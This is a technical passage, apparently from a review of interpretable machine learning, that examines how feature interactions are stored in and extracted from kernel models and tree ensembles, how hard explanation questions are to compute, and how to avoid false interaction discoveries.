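Even exact values may rest on an odd definition of removing a feature. In the method of Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, removing a feature means setting its similarity factor to 1, as if the new virus matched every stored virus on that mutation. With the Gaussian kernel used above, the double mutant's values are then 11/9 for the first mutation and −1/9 for the second, although the second mutation raises resistance in every virus. With a wider kernel, in which a mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.9, they are about 2.8 and 1.7. Both models give the same output for all four viruses,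 so the difference comes entirely from how the function is stored. Removing a feature by averaging over the four viruses instead gives 3 and 2 for either kernel, and QuadraSHAP can also compute these values.

### What is left of premise 4

According to Premise 4, interactions are harder to extract from kernel models than from explicit models. This is true in the sense that extracting them from a kernel model requires a computation, the stored examples and sometimes a decision about how to treat correlated features. These requirements are a minor inconvenience for a pairwise polynomial kernel, but a more serious obstacle for a Gaussian kernel with many features when nobody knows which interactions to look for.

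The recovered list can also be long, which makes it harder to read. Suppose the laboratory also records a third mutation, and of the four stored viruses only the double mutant carries it. The data are then not enough to tell whether the extra 4 belongs to the first and second mutations together, to either of them with the third, or to the third alone. The polynomial kernel splits the 4 among all of these terms, giving 8/9 to each of the three pairs and 4/3 to the third mutation's main effect. A method that minimizes the number of terms would assign all 4 to one of them. Its list would be easier to read, but nothing in the data would support that choice of term over the others.

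Users can shorten a kernel model's list of terms afterwards by dropping the small ones, but the remaining terms describe a slightly different model, so they have to check its accuracy again. Even a kernel designed for decomposition can produce too many terms to read. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, by Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), uses kernels whose terms are orthogonal by construction, but they warn that working out a feature's overall contribution can still become "cognitively intractable for human users". They compare this task to interpreting a random forest by examining every tree.

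## Tree ensembles: how interactions are stored and extracted

A forest's interactions follow from its leaf values by ordinary algebra, so nobody has to examine the trees one by one to find them. A leaf applies to a virus only if the virus meets every condition on the path to that leaf. Writing those conditions as a product turns each leaf into a small formula, and adding the formulas gives the kind of list of interaction terms that an explicit model stores.

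### From leaves to terms

Two trees are enough to represent the running function, f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2. Tree A outputs 0 without the first mutation, 3 with only the first, and 7 with both. Tree B outputs 2 without the second mutation and 3 with it. For the double mutant, the two outputs sum to 7 + 3 = 10.

| Leaf | Value | Conditions as a product | Value × product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first absent | 0 | 1 − x1 | 0 |
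| A: first present, second absent | 3 | x1(1 − x2) | 3x1 − 3x1x2 |
| A: both present | 7 | x1x2 | 7x1x2 |
| B: second absent | 2 | 1 − x2 | 2 − 2x2 |
| B: second present | 3 | x2 | 3x2 |

Tree A equals 3x1 + 4x1x2 and tree B equals 2 + x2, so their sum is the running function. The coefficient 4 is the difference between tree A's leaf values 7 and 3, and no leaf contains it directly. The earlier pair of trees for this function has different splits and leaf values but expands into the same four terms.

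For yes-or-no features, a leaf contributes to every group made up of all the features its path requires to be present and any subset, possibly empty, of those it requires to be absent. The contribution is the leaf's value, with its sign reversed once for each feature in the group that the path requires to be absent. For a continuous feature, the condition is a comparison, such as age over 60, and two such comparisons mark out a rectangle on a heat map. Adding the rectangles gives the pair's heat map, which the purification algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues can put into standard form.

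### Depth limits the order

Expanding a leaf produces only terms whose features appear on its path. The order of an ensemble's interactions therefore can't exceed the largest number of distinct features on any path. A path that tests age three times and weight once involves two features, so it can produce at most a pairwise interaction.

Boosted trees of depth two therefore contain only main effects and pairwise interactions. A depth-two tree can use three features if it splits on x1 first, then on x2 in one branch and x3 in the other. But x2 and x3 are never on the same path, so the tree has no interaction between them.

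Two features can share a path in a tree without interacting in the ensemble as a whole. If one tree expands to x1 − x1x2 and another to x1x2, each contains an interaction, but their sum is x1. Greedy training can easily build the first tree, and the second is then needed to cancel the unwanted interaction term.

An EBM is a tree ensemble in which each tree uses only one feature or one of the selected pairs. Boosting with depth-two trees is less restrictive, since each tree can use any pairs of features. Both models can be converted into sums of curves and heat maps. An EBM is readable because it limits which features can share a path, and people who train other tree ensembles can set such a limit too.

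The limit may even improve accuracy. *Random Planted Forest* (Hiabu, Mammen and Meyer, 2021) suggests that boosting works well partly because it uses shallow trees, since high-order interactions usually take a lot of data to estimate.

### How many terms a deep ensemble can contain

Many ensembles use deeper trees, and the number of possible terms grows quickly with depth. A tree of depth six has up to 64 leaves, and each leaf expands into up to 2^6 = 64 terms, which makes at most 4,096 terms per tree and about two million for 500 trees. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same bound as T × 4^d for T trees of depth d.

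This estimate counts many terms more than once, because the leaves of a tree share parts of their paths. If every split uses a different feature, a tree of depth six contains 63 main effects, 258 pairs and 1,044 larger groups, or 1,365 terms without the constant. Five hundred such trees have at most 682,500 different terms. With only 20 features, the limit falls to 60,459, the number of possible groups of six or fewer features. At depth two, 500 trees have at most 1,000 pairs, the same as the limit that Lou and colleagues set for their GA2Ms.

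Most of the possible terms may be negligible in practice. Butler and colleagues extracted the terms from boosted trees on two tasks and found that the 200 or so largest reproduced the target as well as the full set. However, their trees approximated another model's responses to variations of a single input, and those responses may be simpler than the patterns in a whole dataset.

### What a Shapley score leaves out

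Most users of tree ensembles see Shapley values, not a list of terms. A method called TreeSHAP computes these values quickly by using the structure of the trees. Suppose the four kinds of virus are equally common, so the average output is 5. For a double mutant, learning that the first mutation is present raises the expected output from 5 to 7.5. If the second mutation is already known, learning about the first raises the expected output from 6.5 to 10. The first mutation's Shapley value is the average of those increases, 2.5 and 3.5, which is 3.

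| Virus (x1, x2) | Score of first mutation | Score of second mutation | 5 + both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| 0, 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The first mutation scores 3 in the double mutant and 2 in the virus that lacks the second mutation. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) proves the exact rule behind such scores. A feature receives its main effect, half of each pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Here the main effect is 2.5, and the interaction is 1 in the double mutant and −1 in the other virus, so the scores are 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The 3 is a correct total, but it doesn't show how much comes from an interaction, or with which mutation.

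Comparing scores across many cases helps a little. The alternating sum of the first mutation's four scores is 3 − 2 + 3 − 2 = 2, which is half the interaction, and the second mutation's scores contain the other half. But with 20 features, a feature's score can vary because of any of 19 partners or thousands of larger groups, and the score doesn't show which.

The usual way to rank features over a whole dataset, averaging their absolute scores, loses even more information. It gives 2.5 for the first mutation and 1.5 for the second, the same values the running function would get if its interaction were deleted. Hiabu and colleagues suggest giving each interaction its own importance, which here would be 1.

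A main effect and an interaction can also cancel in a Shapley value. In their example, the function is x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. For a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, which makes the feature look as if it had no effect.

Their software avoids the problem by decomposing XGBoost models, a popular kind of boosted trees, into all their terms. It works tree by tree to save time. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, this takes 3 + 7 = 10 averages, instead of the 31 needed to treat the ensemble as an unknown function of five features. The calculation is still practical only when the order is low.

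### Shapley scores for interactions

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends the scores to groups of any size. For a pair, the method averages the alternating sum of expected outputs over the possible sets of other known features. With only two mutations, there are no other features to average over, so the double mutant's interaction score is 10 − 7.5 − 6.5 + 5 = 1. Subtracting half of this from each mutation's own score leaves 2.5 and 1.5. The prediction is then 5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 10, with the interaction as a separate term.

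The algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, goes through each tree once per prediction. It was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation on a credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on a housing dataset with eight. Scoring larger groups of features still takes much longer because there are so many of them. With 20 features, scoring all the pairs takes about 19 times as long as scoring the single features, and scoring all the groups of five takes about 3,900 times as long.

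Its results on real data reveal interactions that the single scores had hidden. For one Californian house, latitude had a positive Shapley value, but most of it came from the interaction of latitude and longitude, so the exact location mattered more than latitude alone. For one loan applicant, the amount of credit had a strong effect mainly through two interactions, a positive one with the installment rate and a negative one with the duration of the loan. For another applicant, the interactions faded at order five and were almost absent at orders six and seven. These are individual cases, so they do not show how quickly interactions fade in general. Muschalik and colleagues call for user studies to test whether people understand a model better when they see the higher orders.

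The scores also depend on how the method treats an unknown feature. TreeSHAP-IQ follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it, so two ensembles that compute the same function can get different scores if their trees have different shapes. In the correlated population from earlier, 40% of viruses carry neither mutation, 40% carry both, and 10% carry each one alone. With trees A and B, the double mutant's scores are 3.3 for the first mutation and 1.1 for the second. With the earlier pair of trees, they are 2.1 and 2.3, so the second mutation ranks higher. Averaging the function's outputs over the population's values of the unknown feature gives 2.7 and 1.7 for both ensembles, but the amount of computation grows with the number of cases used for the average.

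### A forest with a separate tree for each term

The random planted forest of Hiabu and colleagues keeps each term in its own tree during training. It begins with one tree per feature and repeatedly makes the split that most reduces the error. If it splits a leaf of the first mutation's tree by the second mutation, it puts the two new leaves in a separate tree for the pair and keeps the old leaf in the first mutation's tree. The user can set a maximum interaction order or leave it unlimited.

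Following this rule on the four viruses, without the random restrictions of the full method, takes three splits:

1. Split by the first mutation. Its tree now holds 2.5 for absent and 7.5 for present.
2. Split the viruses that have the first mutation by the second one. The pair's tree receives −2.5 and 2.5.
3. Split the viruses that lack the first mutation in the same way. The pair's tree receives −0.5 and 0.5, and no error remains.

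The second mutation's own tree is still empty. Its main effect of 1.5 is inside the pair's heat map, so this model needs purification too. PlantedML, which maintains the *randomPlantedForest* package, describes the model there as a "directly interpretable tree ensemble", which is fair after purification.

Hiabu and colleagues compared the method with others on artificial data with 500 cases. The table shows each method's average squared distance from the true function with 30 features, of which only two or three mattered.

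| Method | Main effects, smooth | Main effects, with jumps | Main effects and pairs | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted forest, order two or less | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.313 | 0.732 |
| Planted forest, any order | 0.139 | 0.206 | 0.320 | 0.576 |
| XGBoost, depth two to four | 0.164 | 0.228 | 0.366 | 0.604 |
| Random forest | 0.428 | 0.499 | 1.317 | 1.735 |

The readable version, limited to pairs, beat XGBoost in three of the four settings. It came third in the fourth, even though the true function there had no interactions larger than pairs. These results depended on most features being irrelevant. In a test with ten features that all had main effects and interactions, XGBoost was the most accurate. An EBM without pairs did badly on the two sets of main effects, with errors of 0.681 and 0.566, but the researchers had to adapt its code for this kind of problem, and the EBM had no way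 to drop irrelevant features.

Random forests did worst in every column of the table. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (Blum, Hiabu et al., 2025) connects part of this weakness to the usual rule for choosing splits. In the earlier pure interaction example, 5 + z1z2, a first split on either mutation does not reduce error, so the rule does not favor it, even though then splitting on the other mutation would reveal the full interaction.

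### Trees as a tool for reading other models

Extracting interactions from trees now takes so little computation that researchers fit trees to other models to find those models' interactions. ProxySPEX does this for language models. It takes one text, hides random selections of its words, and records the language model's output each time. It then trains boosted trees to predict the output based on which words were visible, and extracts the trees' terms.

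The extraction works upward from the leaves. At each split, it adds the average of the two branches to half their difference times the split feature, which is coded as −1 or 1. In tree A, the leaves 3 and 7 become 5 + 2z2. Combining that with the leaf 0 gives 2.5 + z2 + 2.5z1 + z1z2. Tree B becomes 2.5 + 0.5z2. The two trees sum to 5 + 2.5z1 + 1.5z2 + z1z2, which is the purified form of the running function.

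Butler and colleagues tested this on movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, among other inputs. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, with about a tenth as many queries to the language model. It also reproduced the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than methods that score each word separately. But like other greedy trees, it struggles to find an interaction when smaller subsets of the same features have no effect. The boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function built from ten random groups of five features, with no smaller terms. Butler and colleagues argue that this matters little for language models. In two tasks, when they dropped one feature from a strong interaction, the smaller group was also among the strongest terms more than 80% of the time.

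*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, ProxySHAP. For any chosen group of features, it computes the exact Shapley interaction of the fitted trees in a single pass over their leaves, and the time no longer grows exponentially with tree depth. Across 54 datasets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX and the best regression-based method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models in the tabular tests were themselves boosted trees, which favors a tree-based proxy, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate on other kinds of model.

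The trees never imitate the original model perfectly, so ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in their remaining errors and add them. This correction improves the estimates for pairs when there are fewer than about 30 features, but it can make them worse for larger groups. It also gives almost every group a nonzero value, whereas the uncorrected trees give exactly zero to any group whose features never share a path. A user who wants the result to approach the original model's true interactions therefore no longer gets a short list of nonzero interactions.

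Interactions can also be extracted from models that are not trees. *CUBE*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), queries a model using a balanced design, much like Fisher's agricultural trials, so that all main effects cancel exactly out of the estimated pairwise interactions. On tabular models, it was generally more accurate than several methods based on random sampling, although a regression method did better when many queries were available.

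### Premise 4 for shallow and deep ensembles

Premise 4 is weak for trees of depth two, because a program can convert the ensemble exactly and quickly into the same format as a GA2M. The explicit model may still have fewer feature pairs, because its user can set the number in advance.

A particular pair's interaction is also easy to compute in a deep ensemble. Five hundred trees of depth six have at most 32,000 leaves, and one pass over them gives the coefficient. Deep ensembles have an advantage over Gaussian kernels because many of their interactions can be exactly zero, while Gaussian kernels generally give every group of features a nonzero term. With 1,000 features, those trees can contain at most 129,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, so at least 74% of pairs have no interaction.

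The premise is much stronger for someone who wants the complete list, which can be hundreds of thousands of terms long. High order also makes each listed pair less informative. The interaction between two mutations is the same in every virus if the model has no terms above order two, but in an ensemble of depth six it can change with the other mutations present. In a virus with ten mutations, the interaction is the pair's own coefficient plus those of up to 162 larger groups that contain the pair, so a virologist who looks up only the pair's coefficient could get even the sign wrong.

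## How hard it is to compute answers about each kind of model

Users often want more from a model than its interactions. A doctor may ask which of a patient's measurements were enough to trigger a warning, and a virologist may ask which single mutation makes a virus resistant. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability in terms of such questions. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if the answer is fundamentally easier to compute for models in the first class. This definition provides a wider test of premise 4, that interactions are harder to extract from kernel models and tree ensembles.

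### Questions with exact answers

Suppose a laboratory calls a virus resistant if the running function, f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, is at least 4. The outputs are 2, 5, 3 and 10, so exactly the viruses with the first mutation are resistant. For the double mutant, the questions and answers are:

- Does fixing certain features settle the prediction? Fixing the first mutation does, because 5 and 10 are both at least 4. Fixing only the second does not, because 3 is too low.
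- What is the smallest set of features that settles it? The first mutation alone.
- What is the smallest change that flips it? Removing the first mutation, which lowers f from 10 to 3.
- If only some features are fixed, how many of the possible viruses get the same prediction? With only the second mutation fixed, one of two.
- What are the Shapley values? If the four viruses are equally common, they are 3 and 2 for the score f. For the yes-or-no prediction, coded 1 and 0, they are 1/2 and 0.

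Anyone can answer these questions by trying all four viruses. With 69 mutations there are about 6 × 10^20 possible viruses, so a program needs a method that doesn't try them all.

A problem is in P, or "easy", if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and even finding one of those solutions may be hard.

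Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no. "Harder" means the problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change that flips it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
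| Smallest set that settles it | Hard | Easy | Harder |
| Number of cases with the same prediction | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Answers are easier to compute for both simple models than for neural networks, as most people would expect, but neither simple model is easier than the other on every question. The first three questions are easy for the linear model because each feature affects its score separately. To check whether some features settle a positive prediction, a program sets each remaining feature to whichever value lowers the score more and checks that the score stays above the threshold. To find the smallest change or the smallest set, it ranks the features by how far each can move the score and takes them in order, largest first.

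Counting is hard for the linear model only if its coefficients have many digits. When they are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system, a program can go through the features one by one and tally how many combinations give each total. Even with long coefficients, fast algorithms can approximate the count as closely as the user likes.

### Ensembles that vote

Bassan and colleagues asked the same questions about ensembles whose members vote yes or no. Their results also cover boosted trees, which add up scores and compare the total with a threshold.

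| Question | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of small trees | One linear model | Two linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change that flips it | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set that settles it | Hard | Hard | Harder | Easy | Hard; harder from five models |
| Number of cases with the same prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
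| Shapley values of the prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Even an ensemble of tiny trees can encode a difficult logic problem, so making the trees smaller does not help. For example, a rule might be "resistant if the virus has mutations 1 and 2 but not 3, or has 2, 4 and 5, or ...". For each clause, one tree with three splits votes yes exactly when the clause is true. If the rule has 100 clauses, adding 99 trees that always vote yes makes a single true clause enough for a majority. Checking whether the ensemble predicts resistance for every virus then requires checking whether the rule is always true, which is as hard as any NP problem.

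Answers are easier to compute when an ensemble has few trees. Every case ends in one leaf of each tree, so a program can go through all combinations of leaves and discard those whose conditions contradict each other. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, but ten such trees have about 10^18, so "easy" in the table's second column applies only to very small ensembles.

Two linear models are enough to encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target. One model votes yes if the chosen numbers add up to more than the target, and the other votes yes if they add up to less. If one yes vote is enough, the ensemble outputs no only when the sum equals the target, so checking whether it ever outputs no solves the problem. The difficulty comes from voting, because adding the two models' scores instead would produce another linear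 model, for which the same question is easy to answer. Subset-sum is also hard only for numbers with many digits, so this result matters little for two models with rounded coefficients.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for computing explanations than many shallow ones. But many shallow trees are better for getting a readable list of interactions, because deeper trees can contain higher-order interactions.

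### Additive models without interactions

*Additive Models Explained* covers models that add up functions of one feature each. How hard it is to compute answers about these models depends on which values a feature can take, on the kind of function, and on whether the user asks about the score or about a yes-or-no decision based on it.

| Values of each feature | Functions | Settling sets and smallest change | Shapley values of the score | Shapley values of the decision |
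|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | Any kind | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Any number in a range | Cubic splines | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Any number in a range | Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The method for linear models still works if a program can find the highest and lowest point of each curve. If an input has only a few possible values, the program tries them all. For a cubic spline, it checks the ends and turning points of each polynomial piece. A neural network is harder because each extra layer can double the number of pieces, so a deep network can have too many to search even with a single input.

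The paper also puts EBMs in the hard group, but this does not follow from its definition of an EBM. Its appendix defines an EBM's function as a weighted sum of trees that compare one feature with thresholds. Such a sum changes only at a threshold, so 1,000 thresholds give at most 1,001 different values, and a program can quickly find the highest and lowest. In the hardness proof, the binary digits of one whole number x represent many yes-or-no variables, and the test "x is at least 2^j" is supposed to read digit j. This test can give the wrong digit, because 4 is at least 2 but is written 100 in binary, so its twos digit is 0.

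The proof would work if the trees could test binary digits directly. With ordinary threshold trees, the questions about settling sets and smallest changes are easy to answer, and the Shapley values of the score are easy to compute.

Checking whether a feature can ever affect the decision is easier for continuous features than for discrete ones. For example, a model might compare the score 3x1 + 0.1x2 with a threshold of 1. If both features are 0 or 1, the possible scores are 0, 0.1, 3 and 3.1, so x2 never affects the decision. If x1 can be any number between 0 and 1, changing x2 from 0 to 1 changes the decision when x1 is 0.32. For continuous features and splines, a program therefore only has to check whether the feature's curve is flat. For discrete features, it may have to search for a combination of the other features that puts the score close enough to the threshold for this feature to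 change the decision, which is hard.

### What pairwise terms change

*Additive Models Explained* leaves interactions to future work, but a short argument shows why they matter. Take a model of three mutations:

g = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 2x3 − 5x1x2 − 4x2x3

A virus with no mutations scores 2, and adding just one of three mutations raises the score to 5, 3 or 4, depending on which one. Adding all three lowers it to −1. The worst value for one feature now depends on the others, so a program can no longer treat them separately. To check whether some features are enough to determine a prediction, it has to minimize or maximize a quadratic function of the rest.

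Finding the highest possible score is NP-hard in general, even when every coefficient is 1 or -1. Suppose a model gives 1 point for each mutation and subtracts 1 for each pair on a list of conflicts. If a virus has a conflicting pair, removing one of the two mutations loses 1 point and restores at least 1, so the score does not fall. Repeating this until no conflicts remain leaves a group of mutations whose score equals its size. The highest score is therefore the size of the largest conflict-free group. The mutations outside that group form the smallest set that includes at least one member of every conflicting pair. Finding such a set is the vertex cover problem, one of the NP-complete problems that Barceló and colleagues use in their proofs.

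If the model calls a virus resistant when its score exceeds a certain threshold, it is therefore NP-hard to determine whether there is any virus the model would call resistant. This is true even though every term involves at most two features and every coefficient is visible. Rounding the coefficients would not make the problem easier, because they are already 1 and −1.

Sparsity alone doesn't remove the problem either. Three new mutations can replace one that has many conflicts. The first conflicts with the other two, which divide the original conflicts between them. This raises the highest score by exactly 1. Repeating the replacement produces a model in which no mutation has more than three conflicts, and finding its highest score is still NP-hard.

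What helps is the arrangement of the pairs. Draw a dot for each feature and a line for each interacting pair. If the lines form no loops, a program can start at the ends and work inward. In the function g, x2 is connected to both of the others:

1. If x2 is 0, the lowest contribution from x1 is 0, and so is the lowest from x3.
2. If x2 is 1, x1 can contribute 3 − 5 = −2 and x3 can contribute 2 − 4 = −2.
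3. The lowest score is therefore 2 when x2 is 0 and 2 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −1 when x2 is 1, so the minimum is −1.

The work grows only in proportion to the number of features. A very short list of pairs is manageable even if the pairs form loops. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani's HIV model has four pairs among its 69 mutations. Fixing the value of one mutation from each pair leaves a model without interactions, so the simple method takes at most 16 rounds. For a model with thousands of overlapping pairs, no method is guaranteed to be fast.

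These results do not show that the explicit form itself is an advantage. For yes-or-no features, pairwise formulas, sums of depth-two trees and quadratic kernel models can all represent the same functions, and a program can convert any of them into any other in polynomial time. A question that is easy to answer for one is therefore easy for all three, so none is more interpretable than the others under the definition of Barceló and colleagues.

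A deep tree can be easier to compute with in its stored form than when expanded into interaction terms. With mutations coded 0 and 1, a leaf that requires 40 mutations to be absent expands into 2^40 terms, about a trillion. One pass through the tree answers the first question by checking whether all the leaves still reachable give the same prediction.

### Shapley values of scores and decisions

The difficulty of computing Shapley values does not distinguish explicit models from summed trees either, as long as the user asks about the score and the features are independent. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that under these conditions, computing Shapley values and computing the model's average output are equally hard. The paper's method computes the average for different altered sets of feature frequencies, about as many as there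 are features, then solves linear equations to get the Shapley values.

For the running function, with the mutations in fractions q1 and q2 of viruses, the average is 2 + 3q1 + q2 + 4q1q2. Any explicit model of low order allows the same substitution. For a tree, a program multiplies each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it, and for an ensemble it adds up the trees' averages. All these calculations take polynomial time. (Exact methods for product kernels, described earlier, are fast too.)

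Shapley values can be much harder to compute for one output of a model than for another. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values for the probability from a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if the model has no interactions and every combination of feature values is equally common. For the log-odds of the same model, computing them takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. The probability is harder because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities prevents the average from splitting into a separate part for each feature.

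Dependence between features makes Shapley values harder to compute than any choice of model does. When the calculation averages over unknown features conditional on the known ones, it is NP-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features, and even when the dependence has a very simple form. It is #P-hard when the dependence comes directly from a table of data. Such a simple model is easy to understand, so the difficulty comes from averaging over dependent features.

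*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on how they are defined. For some families of models, including XGBoost trees, computing the conditional version is NP-hard, while computing two versions that ignore what the known features imply about the others takes polynomial time. The paper also finds that Shapley values are easier to compute for ensembles that add scores than for those that count votes.

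### Does computing time measure interpretability?

One objection is that people don't understand a model by running an algorithm on it. A linear model with 10,000 features is easy to compute with, but nobody can take it in. By contrast, a virologist could read a conflict model's whole list of 30 mutations and 40 conflicts in a few minutes, although the general problem is NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues say that their definition is not definitive and that the rankings depend on the choice of question. Their questions also concern single predictions, whereas a list of interactions describes the whole model.

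The results also concern worst cases and how computing time grows with model size. With 20 yes-or-no features, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations in about a second, even if the same question is hard for larger models. For bigger tree ensembles, researchers translate the question into logic or integer programming and use general-purpose solvers. These solvers aren't guaranteed to be fast, but many models trained in practice may be far from the worst case.

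The objection is strongest when an easy computation is used as evidence that people understand a model. A hardness result is more informative because it also limits what a reader can do. If no fast procedure can check whether three mutations alone determine a prediction, a virologist with the full list of coefficients has no reliable shortcut either. In a model with many overlapping pairs, the virologist can read the effect of any one pair but may still be unable to say which mutations were enough to make a particular virus resistant.

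## Whether the listed interactions describe the data

A virologist who reads "mutations 1 and 2 together: +4" usually wants to learn about viruses, not about a formula. Premise 5 is that the list helps with this. The premise fails if another sample of viruses would have produced a different list, or if the model predicts so poorly that its terms have little to do with resistance.

### How the lasso swaps one interaction for another

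With codes −1 and 1, the running function is f = 5 + 2.5z1 + 1.5z2 + z1z2. Suppose a third mutation, z3, has no effect on resistance but usually accompanies the second. Each mutation occurs in half of all viruses, and the first is independent of the other two. In 95% of viruses, the second and third mutations are both present or both absent, so their correlation is 0.9. The products z1z2 and z1z3 are equal in the same 95% of viruses, so their correlation is also 0.9.

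After fitting the main effects, a lasso selects between these products by each one's association with resistance, which is the average of resistance times the product. In a very large sample, the association is 1 for z1z2 and 0.9 for z1z3, but in a small sample both values vary by chance. The table shows two possible samples with λ = 0.5.

| Sample | Association of z1z2 | Association of z1z3 | Lasso coefficient of z1z2 | Lasso coefficient of z1z3 |
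|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |

In sample B, z1z3 gets a coefficient of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. This accounts for 0.9 × 0.45 of z1z2's association and leaves 0.495, just under the penalty of 0.5, so z1z2 is left out of the model. The two models make similar predictions, but the one from sample B includes an interaction with a mutation that has no effect.

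A product can also be a proxy for one of its features. If mutations are coded 0 or 1 and 90% of viruses carry the second one, x1x2 equals x1 in 95% of viruses and their correlation is 0.9. Subtracting each feature's average before multiplying removes this correlation if the features are independent.

A sparse model can list a false interaction when features are correlated. If two normally distributed measurements have averages of 0 and a correlation of 0.9, their product has a correlation of about 0.95 with the square of either one. A lasso that can use products but not squares may therefore report an interaction when the true effect is a curve in a single feature.

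### False discoveries among half a million pairs

Testing many candidate pairs produces false positives even without correlation. If none of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features interacts and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 25,000 will look significant. The strongest will look very convincing because, if the tests are independent, its estimate will typically lie about 4.8 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). A single test would produce a result that extreme about once in 700,000 tries.

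The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A pair's estimated interaction then has to be 5.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. An interaction whose true size is three standard errors passes the ordinary test 85% of the time and the corrected one about 1% of the time. The corrected list contains few false interactions but omits most real ones of moderate size.

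Selective inference corrects each p-value for how the term got onto the list. Suppose a program lists a pair only if its estimate is more than 3 standard errors from zero, and one pair's estimate is 3.2 standard errors away. Its ordinary p-value is 0.0014. But among pairs with no interaction that pass the cut-off by chance, 51% have estimates at least that far from zero, so the corrected p-value is 0.51. A pair at 4.5 standard errors has a corrected p-value of 0.0025 and is still convincing.

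Real selection rules are more complicated because whether a term gets listed depends on all the other candidates. *An Efficient Post-Selection Inference on High-Order Interaction Models* (2015) covers a rule that keeps the terms most strongly associated with the outcome. One of its examples is a term for people with both a high body mass index and a certain gene mutation. Suzumura and co-authors (2017) made such corrections practical for high-order interactions by arranging the terms in a tree, with each pair above the larger groups that contain it. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by another feature can't make a product larger. An upper limit on the strength of a pair's association therefore also applies to every group below it, which lets the program skip whole branches. Das and colleagues use a similar pruning strategy in their later, more powerful version.

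Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling*, begin with a model without interactions and ask whether the data justify adding any:

1. Fit a sparse additive model with a curve for each feature, after adding a little random noise to the fitting problem.
2. Note which features the model kept.
3. Add one product of two features and estimate its coefficient from all the data.
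4. Compute the p-value from the distribution that the estimate would have, given that the model kept those features.

In simulations with 200 cases and 20 features, ordinary p-values were too small, while the corrected ones were valid. Splitting the data also gives valid p-values, but using 180 cases to choose the curves leaves only 20 for the test. Huang and colleagues got shorter confidence intervals because they could use all 200 cases.

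The correction accounts for the choice of main effects but not for the number of pairs tested. If the additive model keeps three of 20 features, 54 pairs include at least one of them, and testing them all at the 5% level yields two or three false findings on average when no interaction is real. A valid p-value also doesn't prevent the method from selecting one product in place of another. The method tests one product at a time, and z1z3 improves a model that lacks z1z2. When tested alone, z1z3 has a true coefficient of 0.9, so a significant result would be correct, but a virologist could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

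### Stability selection and posterior intervals

Stability selection addresses the swaps more directly. It refits the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps only terms that appear in, say, 90% of the fits. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, who introduced the method, proved that the expected number of false terms is at most q²/((2t − 1)p), where q is the average number of terms each fit selects, p is the number of candidates, and t is the threshold. If each fit selects an average of 100 of the 499,500 pairs and the threshold is 0.9, the bound is 0.025 false terms. The proof assumes that all irrelevant terms are equally likely to be selected, and a term like z1z3 violates that assumption.

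Correlation between terms can also keep a real interaction off the list. If the lasso picks z1z2 in 60% of the halves and the correlated term z1z3 in the other 40%, neither reaches the threshold.

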